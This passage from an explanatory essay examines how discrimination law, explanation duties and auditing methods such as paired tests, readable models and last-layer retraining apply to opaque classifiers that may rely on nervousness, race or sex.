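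Nervousness is separable from race in this sense. Even if Black drivers are more often nervous around the police, many are calm, and many white drivers are nervous. A court would normally test a rule that counts nervousness for indirect discrimination, and the rule would be lawful if it were a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Direct discrimination usually has no such defence, except when it is based on age. The case would look much more like direct discrimination if an audit found that the network's supposed signal for nervousness was really a signal for race. The factor the network uses can therefore determine which legal test applies, even if the flag rates for Black and white drivers do not change.

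In the United States, treating someone differently because of a protected trait is called disparate treatment. An employer violates federal employment law if race was a motivating factor in a decision, even when other factors also motivated it. An employer that proves it would have made the same decision without considering race avoids damages but has still broken the law.

Few employers admit to such a factor, so employees often try to show that the stated reason is a pretext. If the reason is false, a jury may, but need not, infer that it conceals discrimination. An employer may generally reject an applicant for being nervous, subject to the rules on disability. But if it says that the applicant lacked experience when the network relied on nervousness, the false explanation could lead a jury to suspect discrimination. An audit that traced the rejection to nervousness might help the employer,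 although a jury could distrust a reason that appeared only after the lawsuit.

### A nervous juror

US lawyers may remove some potential jurors without giving a reason, but not because of race. If the other side shows signs of discrimination, the lawyer must give a race-neutral reason, and the judge must decide whether it is genuine. In *Snyder v. Louisiana* (2008), the prosecutor cited a potential juror's nervousness, and the Supreme Court considered whether that was the real reason for the removal.

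The prosecutor in a murder trial had removed Jeffrey Brooks, a Black college student, from the jury. The prosecutor said that Brooks looked very nervous and might favour a quick verdict on a lesser charge to get back to his student teaching. The trial judge allowed the removal without saying which reason he believed.

The Supreme Court accepted that a juror's demeanour can be a legitimate reason. But a written transcript cannot show how someone looked, and the trial judge had not found that Brooks was nervous. The Court therefore examined the other reason, the time Brooks would miss. Brooks's dean had said that this would not be a problem, and the prosecutor had kept white jurors whose commitments seemed at least as pressing. The Court concluded that the second reason was a pretext, inferred discriminatory intent and reversed the conviction.

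The comparison with the white jurors resembles a paired test built from real cases. If the work commitments had motivated the prosecutor, they should have led to similar decisions about similar white jurors. *Snyder* also shows that nervousness is a useful excuse because it leaves no trace in the written record. When a classifier processes video, however, an auditor can show the recording to other observers.

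Under *Whren*, a good reason can justify a traffic stop even if it was not the officer's actual reason. In jury selection, however, a prosecutor's use of such a reason is evidence against the prosecution.

### Duties to give the reasons used

Lenders have a more direct duty to be accurate. Under Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant didn't reach a qualifying score is not enough. The official commentary requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and forbids leaving out any factor that was a principal reason. If an applicant's nervousness in a recorded loan interview lowered their score enough to be a principal reason for the refusal, a notice that mentioned only income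 would break the rule, even if income alone would have justified a refusal.

The rule leaves some freedom in choosing the principal reasons. The commentary describes two acceptable methods for scoring systems and allows others that give substantially similar results. Both select the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants who reached or slightly exceeded the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

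Suppose an applicant gets 30 points for income and 20 for time in their job. Applicants who just passed average 45 and 32, so the applicant is 15 points short on income and 12 on time in their job, and income is the first reason. If the bank instead compares the applicant with all applicants, who average 40 and 36, the shortfalls are 10 and 16, and time in their job is the first reason. A notice can list several reasons, so both would probably appear. Neither comparison works directly on a network that takes in a recording, because the network gives no points for named factors. The bank would first have to find out what the network was responding to, using methods such as paired tests.

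The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which administers the regulation, said in 2022 that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from this duty. The Bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, but the duty remains because it comes from the Act and the regulation. The changes to Regulation B that the Bureau proposed in November 2025 concerned other matters, chiefly liability for policies that unintentionally disadvantage a group.

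In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice explained this right in its February 2025 judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not meet this requirement, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests.

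Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person significantly affected by a decision made with a high-risk AI system also has a right to an explanation from whoever used the system. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The listed high-risk uses include credit scoring, recruitment and some police work, with exceptions. A minor but improper factor might not be a "main element", so the explanation could reveal less than an audit would.

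The Act, as adopted in 2024, applies Article 86 from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for the listed high-risk systems until as late as December 2027. The proposal covered the article that defines which systems are high-risk, but did not mention Article 86. Such a postponement would leave unclear how far people could use the Article 86 right in the meantime.

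### Choosing among valid explanations

An explanation can be accurate and still conceal the factor that matters. The kind of answer suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* is a counterfactual explanation, which describes how different data would have changed the result. A decision usually has many such explanations, and the company chooses which to give.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, January 2026) illustrates this with an invented loan application. The lender tells a rejected woman that she would have been accepted with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have been accepted if she had been a man. The lender had said it preferred explanations with the fewest changes, so it should have disclosed the second explanation.

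Hinns and colleagues define cherry-picking relative to the lender's own procedure. The procedure consists of the models the lender considers, the methods it uses to generate explanations, and a score u(x, e) for how good explanation e is for applicant x. An explanation is cherry-picked if the procedure could have produced another that scores higher. But an auditor sees only the procedure the lender discloses, and the lender can choose what to disclose after seeing the results.

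Another of their examples shows how. A woman of 30 with an income of €25,000 and a temporary job is refused a loan. Two of the changes that would have reversed the decision are:

- being a man and earning €28,000
- earning €26,000, having a permanent job and being 31

If the lender prefers the explanation with the fewest changes, it will choose the first. The lender could instead prefer the one with the smallest distance, rescaling each number to run from 0 to 1 and counting each yes-or-no change as 1. The first explanation is then at a distance of √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 and the second at √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025, so the lender would choose the second, which does not mention sex. Both measures are standard, so the auditor has no obvious reason to object.

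The researchers also tested detection on US census data, using a program that searches for counterfactuals partly at random. In one test, the auditor had the model, the code and the random seeds (the numbers that fix the program's random choices). The lender claimed to minimise the number of changes but secretly avoided any explanation that changed sex, marital status or family relationship. Its explanations were as good as the best available in all of the first ten cases, but eight of the first hundred were worse. An auditor who picked ten of those hundred cases at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

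Detection was even harder with less access. Hinns and colleagues compared runs that could change any feature with runs that could not change the sensitive ones, using matching random seeds. In 25 of 100 comparisons, the restricted runs needed fewer changes on average, even though they had fewer features to change. Changing the seed often made more difference than hiding the sensitive features, so the quality of the explanations did not reveal the manipulation.

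Rerunning the lender's program shows that it could have produced the explanation, but not how many other runs the lender discarded. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators set the procedure for each industry in advance, including the method, the ranking and the choice of seeds.

Their experiments used one dataset and mainly one way of generating explanations, so the rates may differ elsewhere. The auditor also had to detect selective disclosure, which is harder than detecting the reliance itself. Someone who can submit applications to the lender's model can run a paired test on sex, whatever the lender discloses. Rules that give auditors this access would therefore protect applicants better than rules that only require the lender to hand over its explanations and the code behind them. For a factor with no column in the data, such as nervousness, the auditor would also need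 good enough edited recordings and permission to submit them.

### Whether people meet the same standard

Human decision-makers may be just as hard to understand. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli et al., 2019) argues that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are. Young (2022) reports a similar suggestion from psychologists, that people object to opaque algorithms partly because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

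There is good evidence that the reasons people give are incomplete. The judges in Mecklenburg County seemed to respond to grooming and heavy faces, neither of which court staff had listed. The judges in *Flowers* supplied some of the reasons that justified the stop. An officer who says travel plans raised his suspicions may be sincere but wrong.

Zerilli (2022) develops this argument in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, proposing that when a machine does a person's job, its explanations should normally meet the standards that apply to people. People accept councillors' reasons for a planning decision without examining their brains. A short explanation that refers to something like beliefs and goals is often enough, provided it also predicts the system's behaviour clearly better than chance. Zerilli asks for fuller explanations in some cases, for instance when a system relies on a correlation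 that nobody can make sense of.

This standard is demanding enough to reject some false explanations. Suppose the operators of the system that flags on S say that it relies on the trip cue T. An observer who used T to predict the system's flags would be right about 54.7% of drivers. The explanation fails because randomly flagging the same share of drivers would be right about 53.7% of the time. The test is weaker for a network that uses both cues, because T might predict its flags fairly well, and the explanation could then pass without mentioning nervousness.

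Zerilli also argues that such systems have no ulterior motives, so an observer can assume good faith. That may be true of the network, but its operators choose which explanation to publish, and they can have ulterior motives. Zerilli accepts that an explanation can mislead by naming the wrong factor. If a model uses criminal history and age, which are correlated with race, an explanation that cites race misdescribes the model, although the explanation might still be valuable if it predicts the model's scores.

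Other philosophers reject the call for equal standards. Hill's *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* reconstructs the 2019 argument from two premises: that opaque AI is at least as transparent as people are, and that, if so, the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* defends higher standards for algorithms in two kinds of situation.

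The second premise is the weaker one. If people hide or misunderstand their reasons, that may be grounds for examining people more closely, as the Court did in *Snyder*, rather than for examining machines less. An auditor can also run a network through the same stop a thousand times, changing only whether the driver is calm or nervous. Nobody can test a trooper this way, because the trooper would remember the earlier stops. One network may also assess every driver on a highway, so a single hidden reliance can affect far more people than one trooper's habits would.

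The objection has much less force against a paired test for one named factor than against a demand that operators explain everything a network does. No court requires such a full explanation from an officer, while the paired test takes comparatively little work and answers a question that already matters in law.

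## Removing the factor or choosing a readable model

If an audit shows that the roadside network relies too heavily on nervousness, its operators can try to repair it. They can instead replace it with a readable model, one simple enough for people to follow from input to decision, such as a short list of rules or a formula that adds up a few inputs.

### The case for readable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument for replacing an opaque model with a readable one. Methods such as LIME explain an opaque model by fitting a simpler model to its outputs. The two must disagree somewhere, because otherwise the simpler model could replace the opaque one. An explanation that matches the opaque model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the person who receives it cannot tell whether their case is one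 of those.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. On records from Broward County, Florida, a list of three rules had similar error rates. It predicts an arrest within two years for:

- men aged 18 to 20
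- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences
- anyone with more than three earlier offences

The first rule visibly uses sex, so anyone who objects can ask how well the list works without that rule.

Rudin suggests that the law could forbid companies from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require them to report how well readable models do on the same task.

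Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, compare after-the-fact explanations to the work of an overeager court clerk. A prisoner asks why a judge denied him parole. The clerk looks through the morning's decisions, notices that everyone who got parole had earned a high school equivalency diploma, and gives the lack of one as the reason. The pattern is real, but the judge may not have considered diplomas, so the prisoner could spend a year earning one without improving his chances of parole.

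One objection is that people need a justification for a decision rather than its actual cause. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, argues that a bank may cite any legitimate reason that fits the facts, such as a low credit score. Babic and Cohen reply that the law lets judges do this only because people often cannot know their own motives. That reason does not apply to a readable model, since anyone can work out which inputs produced its decision.

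They criticise LIME, SHAP and similar methods, which approximate a model. The criticism applies less to a paired test, which runs the actual model. They favour a presumption that organisations should use readable models, but would allow an opaque one where there is evidence that it would suit the task better. They give criminal justice as a prime example of where readability may be worth some loss of accuracy.

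### How much accuracy a readable model loses

In principle, the best readable model cannot be more accurate than the best model overall, because readable models are a subset of all models. Rudin's answer relies on the Rashomon set, which is the set of models that predict almost as well as the best one. If this set is very large, it probably contains at least one readable model. Neither argument establishes how much accuracy is lost in practice by choosing a readable model.

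On tabular data, choosing a readable model can reduce accuracy very little. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) trained ten kinds of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. Their readable model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate curve for each input and for some pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 84.3%, compared with 84.4% for the best opaque model. The choice of inputs mattered far more. Earlier figures near 89% depended on two inputs that tend to follow a diagnosis of heart disease, and leaving these out lowered every model's AUC by about 5 points.

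If one readable method performs poorly, a team should try others. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification. A dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best on it.

Opaque models keep improving, however. In the heart study, the readable model matched LightGBM, one of the study's ten models, which combines many decision trees. On *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for predictions from tables, LightGBM originally scored close to the neural network RealMLP (1,532 and 1,569 on a scale like chess ratings). But *TabAbax* (November 2026) reported that a newer model, Kumo-Tabular, won about 95% of its comparisons with other methods on the benchmark. A readable model that matches LightGBM may therefore fall behind the newest models, although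 a win rate does not measure the size of the gap.

None of these comparisons involves video or sound. For photographs, Rudin points to networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images. Such a network might identify a sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known sparrows. Early versions were about as accurate as ordinary networks. People can easily name a bird's throat, but if a roadside version matched two seconds of a driver's answer with two seconds of an earlier driver's answer, nobody could tell whether the words or the hesitation matched. Babic and Cohen accept that a readable model may be less accurate at image recognition. Rudin's premise is therefore well supported for many tables with meaningful columns, but much less so for recordings.

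The police could use only the trip details, without recordings. In the first invented example, this would lower the AUC by about 6 points, from 68% for a system that combines the speech cue S with the trip cue T to 62% for T alone.

### A readable formula with an unreadable input

Suppose the police instead adopt a formula that gives one point for a rental car that cannot be returned on time and one point for "speech irregularity", and flags drivers with two points. Anyone can check the sum, and the formula does not mention nervousness.

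The formula is readable, but one of its inputs comes from a separate, unreadable neural network that decides from the sound whether speech is irregular. If that network's output is the cue S, then among drivers with a late rental, the system flags 90% of the nervous ones and 10% of the calm ones.

The formula still makes an audit easier, because speech irregularity now has its own column, which an auditor can test or delete.

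### Concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model applies the same idea to a whole recording. One part of the model predicts named concepts, such as "implausible travel plans" and "contradictory answers". Another part, often a simple formula, makes the decision from those predictions alone. A trooper who knows that the driver has extended the rental can correct the relevant prediction and see whether the decision changes. Training the first part requires recordings in which people have marked each concept.

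Information about nervousness can leak through the concepts, because the first part usually produces a number between 0 and 1 for each one. If engineers train both parts together, the exact value can carry information unrelated to the concept it is named for. Suppose two drivers give equally implausible accounts of their trips, but the calm one scores 0.92 for implausible travel plans and the nervous one 0.98. If the formula's total is 10c − 9.5, where c is this score, the totals are −0.3 and 0.3, which convert to estimated 43% and 57% chances of drugs. With a threshold of 50%, the system flags only the nervous driver and gives implausible travel plans as the reason.

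Rounding each concept to yes or no would prevent this, because both drivers would get the same total. It would also discard genuine uncertainty about whether a plan is implausible, which may make the decisions less accurate.

Rounding does not help if the concept labels depend on nervousness. Suppose annotators who hear the recordings label borderline travel plans "implausible" for 60% of nervous drivers and 40% of calm ones. The model will tend to learn the same pattern. Engineers could instead give both the annotators and the part of the model that judges travel plans only a written summary of the trip.

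An auditor can check for leakage by running paired recordings and comparing the concept scores as well as the decisions. If the driver's words and trip stay the same, a different manner should not change the score for travel plans.

### Dropping the input

Dropping an input is the simplest repair when the factor has its own column. In the heart study, Bin Tareaf and colleagues set a single threshold for everyone, and the readable model detected a larger share of men's heart attacks than of women's. They compared several repairs:

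| Repair | Gap between men and women in detection | People without a heart attack whom the model correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 points | 67.9% |
| Delete every term that uses sex, without retraining | 4.3 points | 64.8% |
| Use a separate threshold for each sex | 1.3 points | 66.3% |
| Retrain with reweighted cases | 0.9 points | 66.2% |

Deleting sex from the inputs left a third of the gap and cleared the fewest healthy people. Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to proxies, such as terms that combine sex with age, general health or smoking. But the deletion also removed those terms, so the remaining gap must come from other inputs that differ between men and women. Some of these differences may be medically relevant, so the gap alone does not prove that the model still infers sex.

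Separate thresholds worked better, but they require the system to treat people differently according to sex, which the law may forbid.

### Adjusting the input

Sharma, who proposed the test for proxy capacity, also proposed a way to keep part of a revealing input. A second model, the adjuster, calculates a correction g(o) from a person's other inputs o and adds it to the revealing input x. Training minimises

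M(x + g(o), Z)² + λ × (average of g(o)²)

Here Z indicates group membership, and M is a smooth approximation of the highest share of group members in any region of the adjusted input. The second term penalises large corrections, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. After training, the adjuster no longer needs group labels.

Sharma tested this on 2018 census data from California, with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Very low education was a weak sign that a person belonged to the census category "some other race alone", which covers about 12% of people in the data. The results below are for a neural network adjuster:

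| Education input | Highest share of the group in any region | AUC compared with deleting the input |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29.4% | +1.02 points |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | +0.91 points |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | +0.79 points |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | +0.52 points |
| Random noise added | 19.5% | −0.03 points |

The adjusted input kept 51% to 89% of the accuracy that deletion would lose. Adding enough noise to hide the group about as well eliminated the benefit.

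However, the income model also receives the other inputs, which the adjuster used to calculate its correction. If someone's education level is 8 and the correction is 3, the model receives 11. A flexible model could learn to calculate the 3 from the other inputs and subtract it. The inputs together therefore reveal as much about the group as before, even though the education column alone reveals less. An auditor should test the finished model, not only the adjusted column.

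### Retraining the last layer

If a network has no named inputs, engineers can freeze its earlier layers and retrain only the last one on balanced groups, in which the factor no longer predicts the label. The idea is that the earlier layers already detect useful features, and only the last layer weights them wrongly.

The first invented set of drivers contains 600 nervous carriers, 400 calm carriers, 2,700 nervous drivers without drugs and 6,300 calm ones. Taking 400 from each group gives a balanced set of 1,600. Half of the carriers and half of the others in this set are nervous, so S no longer predicts drugs. However, this leaves 84% of the data unused, and someone still has to label the drivers as nervous or calm.

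UNMASK avoids hand labelling by using the cues it has found to form the groups. Ravuru and Srivastava tested this on the classifiers for abusive comments. They measured accuracy separately for abusive and acceptable comments about each of eight groups of people, and reported the lowest of the 16 figures:

| Classifier | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.0% | 55.7% |
| Last layer retrained on groups from UNMASK | 71.8% | 72.1% |
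| Last layer retrained on hand-labelled groups, in an earlier study | 70.1% | Not reported |

The automatic groups did about as well as the hand-labelled ones. BERT's average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%.

Better results for the worst-off group do not prove that a classifier has stopped using words for religion or race. When Ravuru and Srivastava formed the groups from a list of insults that named none of the eight groups, the result for the worst-off group still rose to 64.8% on average, though it varied widely between runs.

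The same repair failed on the task of comparing two sentences, where it lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making the model more robust. Retraining the last layer can only reweight what the earlier layers compute. If the roadside network's early layers combine hesitation and travel plans in the same activations, a new last layer may be unable to keep one without the other. Another method, which trains the classifier alongside a small model that receives only the cues, worked better on the sentences but worse on the comments.

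### Auditing again after the repair

A repair can remove one trace of a factor and leave others. Suppose engineers make the roadside network ignore S and retrain it, and the retrained network relies instead on a cue in the driver's glances that matches nervousness 85% of the time. Before the repair, the system flagged 90% of nervous drivers and 10% of calm ones. Afterwards, it flags 85% of nervous drivers and 15% of calm ones. Its AUC falls only from 62% to 60.5%, and an innocent driver is still almost six times as likely to be flagged if nervous.

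An auditor who checked only S would find no remaining influence. Paired recordings that differ in the driver's whole manner would show that the effect of nervousness had fallen only from 80 to 70 percentage points. The second audit should therefore test the factor itself, not just the cue the engineers removed. It should also use new recordings, because the engineers may have adjusted the repair until it passed on the old ones.

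There is little direct evidence on how often a retrained model turns to another trace of the removed factor. The heart study shows that a gap can survive deletion, but the researchers did not retrain the model after deleting sex, so the result does not measure substitution. In the profession experiment by Marks and colleagues, reliance on gender did not return with further training, but the classifier was small and the researchers had removed 55 features instead of one. Erasing an internal direction can also leave traces behind, as happened with chest tubes in the study by He and colleagues.

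Because each retraining can also return a different network, the auditor will have to run the paired test again after every repair.
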